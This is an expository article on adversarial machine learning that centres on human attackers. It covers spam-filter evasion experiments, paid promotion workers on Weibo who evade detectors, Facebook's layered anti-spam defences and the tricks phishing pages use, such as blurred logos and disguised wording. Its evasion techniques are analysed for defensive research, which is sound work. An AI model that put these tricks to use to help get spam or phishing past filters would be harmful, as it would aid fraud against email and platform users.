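# Human attackers and defenders in adversarial machine learning

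## The standard threat model and the people it leaves out

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Some early work, around 2004, dealt with how senders could reword messages to get past spam filters. Image recognition became the main subject after 2013. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,000 papers in the field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Most of this research represents the attacker as a mathematical limit on how far an input may change. A smaller body of work covers who the attackers are, what they want and what resources an attack takes, as well as the people who build and guard the systems.

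### Classifiers and three ways to attack them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect perhaps a hundred thousand emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". They then run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels, and use the trained filter on unlabelled messages. The filter may treat "Viagra" as strong evidence of spam and a colleague's name as evidence against it. It relies only on such correlations, so people who know or guess them can exploit them.

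Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. A familiar example is a spammer misspelling words that would identify a message as spam. Researchers more often study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. The changes are usually small and computed.

Poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) imagine a spammer who plans to sell watches with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words occur cannot tell the two apart. If its owner retrains it on the harmless messages, it may let the advertisement through.

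In model extraction, someone copies a model's abilities by sending it many inputs, called queries, and collecting its answers. A firm that wanted to copy a rival's translation service could send it a few million sentences and train its own model on the translations. Training on another model's answers in this way is called distillation. NIST uses "model extraction" more narrowly, for attacks that recover details of a model's architecture or its internal numbers.

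### The attacker as a formula

A threat model describes who might attack a system and their goal, knowledge and capabilities, and researchers usually add the attacker's strategy. The attacker normally wants the model to make either a specific error, such as labelling a particular cat a dog, or any error at all. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the parameters (the internal numbers set by training). A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, and grey-box attackers fall somewhere between. Capabilities are what the attacker can change, which might include the training data or the source code, or only the inputs. The strategy is the method of attack. White-box attacks usually rely on the gradient, a calculation that shows which small change to an input would most change the model's output.

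For evasion, the usual statement of the problem fits on one line:

find x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

Here x is the original input, for example a photograph stored as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. The classifier is f, so f(x′) is the label it gives to the altered input x′. The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, the vertical bars stand for a measure of its size, and ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest size allowed. Researchers measure size in several ways: the largest change to any single pixel, the number of pixels changed, or the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. Under the first measure, on greyscale images whose pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 0.3. To test a defence, researchers attack each image in a test set within the budget and report the share that the model still labels correctly.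 A robust model is one trained to keep that share high.

Researchers have a good reason to assume the strongest attacker. An attacker with full knowledge of a model can send it anything an outsider can, so a defence that holds against the informed attacker also holds against the outsider, and researchers don't have to guess which one they will face. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to analyse white-box attacks, which assume this full knowledge, is to test systems against worst-case adversaries, though they call the assumptions very strong. Barreno and colleagues also overestimate the attacker when in doubt, a custom they take from computer security in general. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the principle to check other researchers' experiments. If a defence appears to do better against a white-box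 attacker than against a black-box one, the white-box test was probably incomplete, because the white-box attacker could have used the black-box attack.

This reasoning holds only if the strong attacker's options include all of the weak attacker's. The attacker in the formula may know everything about the model but cannot change any pixel by more than ε. A teenager with a marker pen who knows nothing about the model can black out half the picture, and a guarantee against the formula's attacker does not cover that change.

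In general, no known method can quickly find the true worst case within the budget, so researchers test a defence with the best attack they have. By 2018, people with better attacks had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported.

### From costs to small perturbations

The early theory left out fewer people. Barreno and colleagues, who published a first version of their taxonomy in 2006, sort attacks along three axes. An attack is causative if the attacker influences the training data and exploratory if the attacker only exploits a finished model. It violates integrity if it lets harmful material in and availability if it keeps legitimate material out. It is targeted if it aims at one particular input and indiscriminate otherwise. Two options on each axis give eight classes, and the watch seller above carries out a causative attack on integrity.

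In this scheme the attacker and defender each have a cost function, which assigns a number to every verdict the classifier can reach about an input, negative if the verdict is a gain. The examples are more detailed than the formal game. A spammer who disguises a message too heavily will sell less, which limits how much disguise is practical, and needs some feedback to learn whether the message arrived. Barreno and colleagues also suspect that attackers seldom fool a finished model just to block legitimate traffic, since there are easier ways to shut down a service. The formal game counts outcomes but not the attacker's labour, and for convenience it treats each loss to the defender as a similar gain to the attacker.

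In 2011, Huang and colleagues warned that a threat model with an all-knowing attacker may be overly pessimistic, so researchers should consider what a realistic attacker can find out and measure the effect of that information. Gilmer and colleagues quote this passage.

The field then narrowed. In 2013 Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently used gradients to compute inputs that fool a model, and Szegedy's group showed that an image-recognition network could fail after a change too small for a person to notice. That observation had no security purpose. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later proposed counting errors within a small distance of each image. They meant this as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder ones. The easy scoring attracted many researchers. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow,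 found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. Many of those papers presented their work as security, although the solutions had mostly not carried over to harder problems.

Their objection was that few real attackers have any reason to stay within ε. They searched for a product or service whose attacker would have to keep a change undetectable and could not find a compelling one. What attackers do have to preserve differs from case to case:

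| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete likeness to a given original | None found |
| The content of a given original | A pirated stream of a boxing match, which viewers will watch even if the picture is oddly cropped |
| An innocent appearance, with a free choice of input | A banned visitor in disguise, who has to pass a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| A working payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
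| Nothing | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The stock example in the defence papers was a stop sign with subtle markings that a self-driving car would misread. Such a sign takes effort and expertise to make and may not work on the model in the car. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and hides it from any model, and people already do it. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues make the same argument about number plates. A driver who wants to escape traffic cameras would prefer a clear spray that overexposes the photograph to subtle markings on the plate, since the spray also defeats the human reviewer.

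Gilmer and colleagues backed the argument with a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The best defence of the time had survived many attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3. When the researchers removed that limit and changed only the background, so that a person could still read the digit, the defence failed every time. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle and used no knowledge of the model, needed a median of six queries to produce an error.

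Many defences of this kind also make the model worse on ordinary inputs. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened model was worth choosing over an undefended one only if attackers of exactly the assumed type were present at least 7.1% of the time. Somebody has to estimate how often such attackers will be present, because the formula doesn't provide that figure.

Goodfellow disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them at will, and gradient methods find errors of that kind. This is a fair defence of studying computed attacks, but it does not establish whether anyone outside a laboratory would bother to use them.

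Gilmer and colleagues had little direct evidence on that question, and they called their own scenarios sketches. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) provided better support. Its team had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and found that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than computed ones and just as hard to defend against. Ivan Evtimov had worked on the best-known adversarial stop signs, the ones with stickers, which Gilmer and colleagues had criticised. The researchers carried out the attacks themselves, so the exercise shows which attacks are easy but is weaker evidence of which ones outsiders choose.

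Some attacks by outsiders don't depend on keeping a perturbation small. For example, ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes. According to federal prosecutors, one man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

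### What the formula has no term for

The formula describes an attack already under way and has no term for motive. Attackers want f(x′) ≠ y only as a means to something else. The spammer wants sales and the benefit fraudster wants the payment, and neither will attack the model if there is an easier way to get the money.

ε also does not measure effort. A change within a tiny budget may require a specialist who has the model's parameters, while putting a bag over a sign takes little skill even though it far exceeds the budget. Evtimov and colleagues prefer to use a work factor, a concept used in computer security since the 1970s. Designers can rarely make a system unbreakable, so they try to make breaking it take more effort than it is worth.

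The mathematical attacker can also fail any number of times without consequence. In practice, a person who uploads a forbidden image to a social network may lose the account at the first attempt, and a driver with a doctored number plate may be questioned by the police. These risks matter because attackers seldom succeeded on the first try in the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, even when they knew every component thoroughly. The team therefore suggests that systems stop responding after several suspicious inputs.

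The formula describes the model f on its own, but a deployed model has other software and checks around it. For example, a phone can measure the depth of a face as well as photograph it, and a bank teller can compare a cheque with the amount the machine read. These additions may stop an attack that fools the model, but they can also introduce vulnerabilities, which Evtimov and colleagues often traced to the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models.

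Machine learning systems also depend on the people who run them. In *Securing Machine Learning Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, an AFCEA opinion piece on defence and cybersecurity, Morgan Livingston points to analysts who trust a machine's output too readily and teams with no time to follow up false alarms. She adds that collecting clean data and retraining a model after a poisoning attack is expensive, which gives the model's owner a reason to delay, and that many people in industry still regard such attacks as futuristic.

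Official terminology stays close to the technical model. The newest version is a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), which NIST released on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the focus as attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions on its own, and the draft has a new index for them. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* traces the change to an executive order of September 2026.

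The draft's abstract lists attackers' goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. In the 2025 edition, "goal" means the property of the system that the attacker violates (availability, integrity or privacy), with a further category for people who get round a generative model's restrictions in order to misuse it. A bored student and a criminal gang who extract the same forbidden answer from a chatbot therefore have the same goal. That is enough for engineers who need a common name for an attack, but predicting whether the student or the gang will attack again requires knowing more about them.

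The 2025 edition notes that "system" can also mean the organisational and social surroundings in which people build and use the technology. This wider view, called sociotechnical, treats people, organisations and technology as one system whose security depends on all of them. For a spam filter, that system includes the customers who buy from spam, the user who clicks "not spam" and the engineer who decides when to retrain.

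Six questions help apply the idea to a particular attack. What does the attacker want? How much skill does the attack take? How much time and money does it require, and what does the attacker stand to lose if caught? Does the attacker work alone, in a loose crowd or inside an organisation that divides the labour? Can the attacker see whether an attempt has worked, and how soon? What does the defender know about the attack, and what can they change with the resources they have?

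## How people learn to get past a spam filter: an experiment with 265 participants

Spam was one of the first problems for which researchers calculated an attacker's best move. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who weighs the value of a delivered message against the cost of disguising it. The spammer has an ideal message x, the one that sells best, and looks for a version x′ that gets past the filter f as cheaply as possible:

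minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = "not spam"

The cost c(x, x′) is what the spammer loses, such as sales, by sending x′ instead of x. In the simplest case it is the number of words changed. If every version that would get past the filter costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends x unchanged.

Dalvi and colleagues worked out this spammer's strategy against Naive Bayes, the usual type of spam filter at the time. Naive Bayes scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores. If "Viagra" occurs in 8% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate messages, its score is ln(8/0.1), or about 4.4. If "meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate messages, its score is ln(1/10), or about −2.3. Two words like "meeting" outweigh one "Viagra", so a spammer who knows the scores adds the words with the lowest scores until the total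 falls below the filter's threshold.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer who adds words to messages to get them past a filter, using 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for each delivered spam and lost one for each added word, and could add up to 20 words. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The researchers then built a filter that works out, for each incoming message, which spam messages a perfect spammer would have turned into it, and this filter missed 93.

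The new filter also raised no false alarms, while the ordinary filter raised two. A perfect spammer never sends blatant spam when disguising it is easy, so the new filter treats messages that look like blatant spam as legitimate. If applied literally, this rule also delivers blatant spam from anyone who doesn't bother to disguise it. Dalvi and colleagues remarked that real adversaries often act suboptimally, and left the problem for later work. They also assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's scores.

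*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Its spammer has one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and a test account for trying others. An algorithm starts from the message that passes and undoes its differences from the ideal spam one at a time, or swaps two changes for one, keeping each step only if the result still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that, if all word changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested the algorithm on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against Naive Bayes, with a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack took about 261,000 queries and ended with 23 changed words. Using a list of 1,000 common words cut the queries to about 25,000 but raised the changes to 34. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer with some knowledge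 of email could succeed with far fewer queries, but they did not study any spammers.

### The task and the pay

For *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) hired 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to try to get emails past a spam filter. Each participant passed a short English test, read a tutorial and completed one or two tasks, and together they completed 482. Each task showed the participant one of ten spam or phishing emails and gave them 20 attempts to rewrite it so that it would pass a hidden filter while staying close to the original. The first five attempts were for practice and did not count towards the final score.

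The filter was a Naive Bayes classifier that checked which of 500 words a message contained. Ke and colleagues had chosen the words whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail, and the filter classified about 91% of messages correctly in tests. After each attempt, participants saw immediately whether the message had passed and, if so, its score, but they received no explanation of how the filter or the scoring worked.

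The experiment randomly varied the reliability of the filter's verdict and the scoring rule. In one condition, the verdict flipped 10% of the time, so a bad attempt occasionally passed and a good one occasionally failed. One scoring rule penalized every filter word that the participant added or removed, while the other did not penalize swapping a word for a synonym or for a string that differed by one or two characters.

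A message that passed at cost c scored 100·e^(−1.5c), and the pay for a task was $1 plus 4 cents for each point of the best score:

| Cost c | Score | Pay if this is the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $5.00 |
| 1 | 22.3 | $1.89 |
| 2 | 5.0 | $1.20 |

A blocked message scored nothing, so a participant who never got through the filter earned $1. The scheme paid well only for messages that got through almost unaltered, because the first unit of cost took away $3.11 of the possible $4 bonus and the second took away another 69 cents. A sample screen in the paper shows a score of 57, which corresponds to a cost of about 0.37, so the costs were evidently scaled rather than plain counts of changed words.

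### What the participants learned

Some of the ten emails were much harder than others, so Ke and colleagues rescaled the scores for each email to run from 10 to 100. The average score was 26.87 without noise and 20.29 with it. The filter blocked 77% of attempts without noise and 82% with it. Both differences were statistically significant.

Five percentage points may seem a small effect, but the flips alone should have pushed the figure the other way. If the participants in the noisy condition had written equally good messages, the filter would have blocked 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones:

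0.9 × 77% + 0.1 × 23% = 71.6%

The rise to 82% therefore comes from people learning less. If p is the share of messages written with noise that the filter would have blocked without any flips, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.82, so p is 90%. Participants wrote messages that could beat the filter about 10% of the time with noise, compared with about 23% without it.

A likely reason is that 10% noise makes far more than 10% of the reported successes false. Out of 100 attempts in the noisy condition, about 90 would have failed without the noise, and the flips let nine of those through. About ten would have passed, and the flips blocked one. The participants therefore saw about 18 successes, half of them false. Anyone who built the next attempt on a false success was starting from a message that the filter would normally block.

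Ke and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the noisy tasks. It estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of a block, which are the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing.

| Factor | Odds of a block multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The filter flipped its verdict on the previous attempt | 22 |
| Each earlier flip in the same task | 1.5 |
| Each further attempt made | 0.68 |
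| Ten percentage points more of the email's words on the filter's list | 2.2 |

After a flip, an attempt that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of failing would fail about 96% of the time. Each earlier flip also had a smaller effect that lasted for the rest of the task. The regression does not separate false successes from false failures, so its results are consistent with the explanation above but do not prove it.

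Participants got better at passing the filter with practice in both conditions, and they improved faster without noise. But the scores of the messages that passed did not clearly improve over the 20 attempts. Participants therefore did not clearly learn to get through at lower cost, although the experiment paid them for doing so and low cost is the calculating spammer's whole aim.

Their edits also differed from those in the models. Dalvi and colleagues had simulated a spammer who replaces words with synonyms from a lexical database, but synonyms made up less than 3% of the participants' edits. Swaps of one or two characters made up more than 45%. Some of these were accidental, since many short words differ by only a letter or two. However, more than 22% of the two-character swaps produced strings not in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling. A misspelling takes little thought,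 and readers still understand the word even though it no longer matches the filter's list.

Participants spent more time on their next attempt after their score had risen, and less after two failures in a row or two equal scores. Ke and colleagues had expected repeated failure to prompt more thought.

Participants also did worse on emails with higher coverage, meaning that a larger share of the email's words appeared on the filter's list. Engineers usually keep such lists short so that a filter does not learn accidental patterns, but Ke and colleagues warn that a short list leaves the spammer more room. The evidence on coverage is weaker than the evidence on noise, because participants were randomly assigned to noisy filters, whereas coverage depended on the email, and the ten emails could have differed in many other ways.

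Ke and colleagues built a program that imitates the participants. It predicts which filter words a person will change next, based on their last two attempts, the feedback and some demographic details. The predictions were right 97% of the time, but high accuracy is easy to reach if most of the 500 words stay the same between attempts. The simulated evader's scores are a more useful check. They averaged 29.94 without noise and 20.75 with it, close to the human scores. The program learned from the same experiment, so this match does not establish how well it would predict other people.

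Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, used the simulated evader to strengthen a filter. They trained the filter, let the evader rewrite the spam, added the rewritten messages to the training data and repeated the cycle. The retrained filter caught more of the messages the human participants had written. They also found that people were much less effective than computed attacks, and concluded that computed attacks probably overestimate the risk in many settings.

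### Why a spammer might do better

The participants were beginners who had 20 attempts and could earn at most $5. Ke and colleagues would have preferred spammers and phishers but could not recruit enough of them. They assumed that real evasion is largely manual because they knew of no general-purpose tools for it. A professional can keep test accounts for months, reuse a message that works and write a program to produce variants. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people start learning to evade a filter than of how skilled they eventually become.

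It is also not clear that people produce better disguises than programs do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers replaced words in film reviews to make a language model misjudge whether the reviewer liked the film. Other crowdworkers found the altered reviews about as natural and grammatical as those produced by four automated attacks. A spammer who automated the work would therefore not necessarily lose readers.

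The cost function also doesn't account for a common trick, described in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024), in which attackers insert text that the filter reads but the recipient cannot see. Hidden words don't weaken the sales pitch, but the experiment penalized every added filter word.

A more basic problem with the recommendation to add noise is that the filter would block honest mail. If it flipped 10% of its verdicts, someone who receives 50 honest messages a day would lose about five. Dalvi and colleagues treated losing an honest message as 10 to 1,000 times as bad as receiving a spam message. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to balance accuracy against resistance to evasion, but they tested only one level of noise. An engineer could protect honest mail by flipping only the verdicts of "spam", but the filter would then deliver a tenth of the undisguised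 spam.

The flips hampered people who did not know about them, but a spammer who did know could exploit them. Under the experiment's rules, a participant could have submitted the original email unchanged every time, with a 10% chance on each attempt of scoring 100 and earning $5. Over the 15 attempts that counted, the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%, if the filter drew a new flip each time. For someone who sends a million copies of a message, a 10% delivery rate with no effort may be enough.

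### Hired workers on Weibo

People who deceive for money are harder to study, but some leave records. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) examined two Chinese websites where customers hire crowds to promote things on Weibo, a microblogging network that then had more than 500 million users. Most jobs involved reposting a spam message or following a customer's account. The sites published their transactions to attract workers, so the researchers could collect about three years of records, covering 20,416 campaigns made up of 1,012,923 tasks. They identified 28,947 worker accounts that were still active and another 5,558 that Weibo had blocked.

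More than three quarters of these accounts had been active for at least a year, and their follower counts were unremarkable, so they did not look like hastily made fakes. They could be recognized by how their owners used them. Two thirds of the workers had exchanged comments with at most one other person. They posted in bursts, and only 10% of their posts came from phones, compared with 36% to 46% for ordinary users. Some hid their paid work among harmless posts that automated tools took from a shared collection.

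Wang and colleagues trained detectors on 35 such features. The best detector was about 95% accurate, and 99% accurate for workers who had done more than 100 tasks. Those workers made up 8.9% of all workers but did 90% of the work.

To estimate what would happen if workers adapted, the researchers then altered features in the real account records, so the results describe simulated workers. If all workers knew the detector perfectly and each chose their own best changes, altering one feature would let 20% to 50% of them escape detection, depending on the detector, and altering five would let 99% escape. If they all used the same strategy, they would have to alter 15 features to reach 99%.

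Wang and colleagues considered such knowledge unrealistic, because a worker would have to set up huge numbers of accounts and wait to see which ones Weibo banned. More plausibly, a worker would look at a sample of normal users and change whichever of their own features differed most from that sample. With 15 changes, this approach let up to 98% of workers evade the most vulnerable detector, while 15 changes chosen at random worked for fewer than 40%. Detectors based on decision trees were harder to evade. Even crude information about normal behaviour would therefore help a worker, though much less than access to the detector would.

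The simulation treats all changes as equally difficult, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. A worker can easily wait between posts but cannot easily make strangers reply to them. The websites can also adapt on their workers' behalf, for example by imposing a delay between tasks or corrupting the records used to train detectors. By late 2013, at least one of the sites had responded by restricting its transaction records to verified participants, which made training data harder to get. Wang and colleagues proposed a study in which real workers would try to evade the detectors, but had not yet carried it out.

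### Two ways to model an imperfect attacker

Since people don't find the cheapest attack, a defender needs another way to predict what they will do. One method from game theory is quantal response. An attacker chooses better options more often than worse ones but sometimes makes mistakes, and expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If U(a) is the value of option a to the attacker, the probability of choosing it is

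P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / Σ e^(λU(b))

where the sum runs over all the options b. The number λ (lambda) measures how reliably the attacker picks the best option. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the attacker approaches the perfect spammer of Dalvi and colleagues.

Suppose a spammer can misspell the suspicious words, add harmless ones or rewrite the message from scratch, and that these options are worth 3, 2 and 1 units:

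| Option | Value | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | 3 | 33% | 67% | 95% |
| Add harmless words | 2 | 33% | 24% | 5% |
| Rewrite the message | 1 | 33% | 9% | under 1% |

If the filter's owner trains it to recognise misspellings and their value to spammers drops to 0, the model with λ = 1 predicts that 67% of spammers will add harmless words, 24% will rewrite their messages and 9% will keep misspelling. A defender who assumed that spammers always choose the best option would prepare only for added words.

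To use the model, a defender needs a record of many choices by people like the expected attackers, including the options they had and the value of each. In the example, 67 misspellings for every 24 additions give λ = ln(67/24)/(3 − 2), or about 1. The estimate depends on the units of value, so a λ measured in an experiment with small payments does not apply directly to a criminal business. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey of games in which a defender commits to a strategy and an attacker responds, describes a version that replaces objective values with subjective ones. Researchers have several rival models of human error, and *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) reports no consensus on which fits best. It proposes learning the attacker's pattern of choices from past behaviour instead of choosing a model in advance.

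Quantal response with a fixed λ does not describe learning. The participants in the spam experiment did not know what their options were worth, and the noisy filter gave them false information about it. Their mistakes came partly from what the filter had shown them, so a defender would need to model their beliefs as well as their carelessness.

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and two co-authors introduced in 2009, deals with beliefs directly. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) applied it to spam. The defender doesn't know what the spammer wants or believes, and describes that uncertainty with a probability distribution. A computer draws many possible spammers from this distribution and works out the best attack for each. The defender then estimates the probability of a given attack as the share of these spammers who choose it.

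For example, suppose a spammer gains 10 units from a delivered message and is considering adding the word "meeting". The defender thinks the spammer is equally likely to expect the word to cut the chance of a block by 50 or by 10 percentage points, for an expected gain of 5 units or 1 unit. The defender also thinks that adding the word is equally likely to lose the spammer 0.5 or 2 units, independently of the expected gain. The gain exceeds the loss in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the defender estimates a 75% chance that the spammer will add the word.

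Now suppose the filter's training data contain 135 messages about watches. Of the 110 that are spam, 10 contain "meeting" and 100 don't. Of the 25 honest ones, 20 contain it and 5 don't. The share of spam that the filter should expect in each group depends on what its owner assumes about spammers:

| Assumption | Spam among messages with "meeting" | Spam among messages without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers never adapt | 10 of 30 (33%) | 100 of 105 (95%) |
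| Spammers always add the word | 110 of 130 (85%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Spammers add the word 75% of the time | 85 of 105 (81%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

The defender in the middle row has the same flaw as the 2004 filter. It expects a perfect spammer, so it delivers plain spam. The uncertain defender remains suspicious of both versions, but whether to block them is a separate decision. If losing an honest message is ten times as bad as receiving a spam, the filter should block only when the probability of spam exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Neither version reaches that threshold, so both go through.

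Naveiro and colleagues tested their method on 4,601 emails, with simulated spammers who could add one word to each message. The method classified 92% of the emails correctly, compared with 76% for Naive Bayes. They then gave the spammers beliefs that differed from what the defender had assumed. The method's accuracy stayed above 87%, and it did better than a filter built on a single guess about those beliefs when the beliefs varied widely. When the guess was right, the two did about equally well, and a defender who exaggerated the uncertainty did worse.

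All of these simulated spammers chose the best attack given their beliefs, so the tests include misinformed attackers but no careless or discouraged ones. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the filter has to consider every message a spammer could have altered to produce the one it received. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) presents a variant that moves this computation to the training stage.

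The method needs clean examples of spam and legitimate mail, which are easy to get. It also needs evidence of how much a spammer gains from a delivered message, how much they lose by changing one, and how likely they think they are to be caught. Naveiro and colleagues chose these figures themselves. They set the spammer's average gain at 5 units with a standard deviation of only 0.1, which implies high confidence even though nobody had asked spammers. They suggest that a defender who repeatedly faces the same opponents could start from such guesses and correct them after each round of attacks.

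## What attackers do to deployed detectors: Facebook, phishing pages and a contest

People who attack a large website usually learn much less than the participants in the spam experiment, who found out immediately whether each message had passed the filter. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined three real cases: Facebook's defences against spam, a commercial detector of phishing pages, and a contest in which security enthusiasts tried to get phishing pages past seven detectors. The team combined university researchers with employees of security companies and of Meta, Facebook's owner.

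### A spammer on Facebook

Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link to a paid site. In a typical research paper, the spammer would send the picture to a classifier, check the result, change some pixels and repeat until the picture passed. On Facebook, a post has to get through four layers of defence, and only the last one deals mainly with the picture.

The first layer, automation, detects programs that act in place of people. If the spammer writes a script that uploads a hundred versions of the picture in an hour, this layer can block the script whatever the picture shows. Many query-and-adjust attacks would fail here, including Lowd and Meek's, which needs thousands of queries.

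The spammer therefore slows down and posts by hand, which requires accounts. The access layer checks whether the poster gained access legitimately. Spammers often use fake or hijacked accounts, and some use stolen access tokens, which let an app act for a user.

If the account looks genuine, the activity layer checks whom it contacts, what mix of actions it takes and how fast it acts. Spammers have trouble imitating ordinary users because a single post earns almost nothing, so they have to post a lot. An attacker who posts rarely and carefully copies normal behaviour may get through, but Facebook can accept that because such attacks would seldom be profitable and should be rare.

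The application layer examines the content itself, with separate classifiers for nudity, hate speech and other forbidden material. These classifiers are the neural networks that researchers usually attack in their papers. If the earlier layers work well, most violations that reach this layer come from real users and are small in scale.

Facebook may then ban the account, delete the post, show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop programs) or wait and see. The layers also share information, so an account that looks only slightly suspicious may get a lower limit on how often it can post, and two identical posts can have different outcomes.

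Suppose the spammer's post disappears. The nudity classifier may have caught the picture, but Facebook may also have noticed that the account was a week old or had sent the same link to forty strangers. The spammer blurs the picture, opens another account and posts more slowly, and this time the post stays up. The spammer can't tell which of the three changes mattered, or whether Facebook is just waiting to remove the post later. Keeping the old account and changing only the picture wouldn't settle the question either, because the account now has a suspicious history.

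An attacker who adjusts a picture query by query can succeed only if each new verdict reflects the change in the picture. Facebook confuses attackers much as the noisy filter did in the spam experiment. Unlike that filter, it doesn't deliberately block honest posts, but it may leave some spam up for a while.

Apruzzese and colleagues call a system like this invisible because ordinary users may not know whether, when or why it has acted. Their description reflects Facebook's own experience and includes no figures for how much spam each layer stops. They also warn that a complicated system is not necessarily strong, and their second case is an example.

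### Phishing pages that a detector doubted

A phishing page imitates the website of a company such as PayPal to collect passwords or card numbers. To find out whether phishers use adversarial examples, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then turned to a leading security company, whose detector uses several image classifiers to compare logos, overall appearance and login forms with those of known brands. The detector gives each page a score, and the company's analysts review pages with inconclusive scores.

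In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those imitating the 40 websites that phishers targeted most, it marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers searched screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100. They had inspected about 4,600 by then, so roughly 2% qualified. The rest had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a company's new logo or a background that changes often, as Netflix's does.

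The researchers then recorded the tricks on each of the 100 pages:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Parts of the page masked | 3 |

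The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Six pages, for instance, had neither a logo nor a company name. Most of the common tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used such methods for decades. They take little skill and no knowledge of the model, and the changes are often far larger than the small budget ε in the standard formula allows.

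This is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but it does not show that they use only simple tricks. The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A phisher who used gradients would try to make the detector confident that the page was harmless, and the analysts would never have seen a page that succeeded. The sample could also overstate how often phishers try to evade detection, since a blurred logo may be the result of careless copying. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that only the person who made a page could say for certain how they did it, but they consider gradients unlikely because simpler methods work.

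Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) covered some of the pages missing from this sample in a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They tested visual detectors on 451,514 phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023, and analysed 6,000 failures by hand. Many pages had escaped detection through equally simple changes, such as removing or recolouring the logo or writing "facebook" in capitals. Others lacked the login form that some detectors look for. Still others resembled legitimate pages in the models' internal measurements, which could be deliberate or accidental. The failures are better evidence of what fools such models than of what phishers intended, because the detectors were research models that Ji and colleagues had retrained, and the phishers had probably not aimed at them in particular.

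### What a perfect score cost

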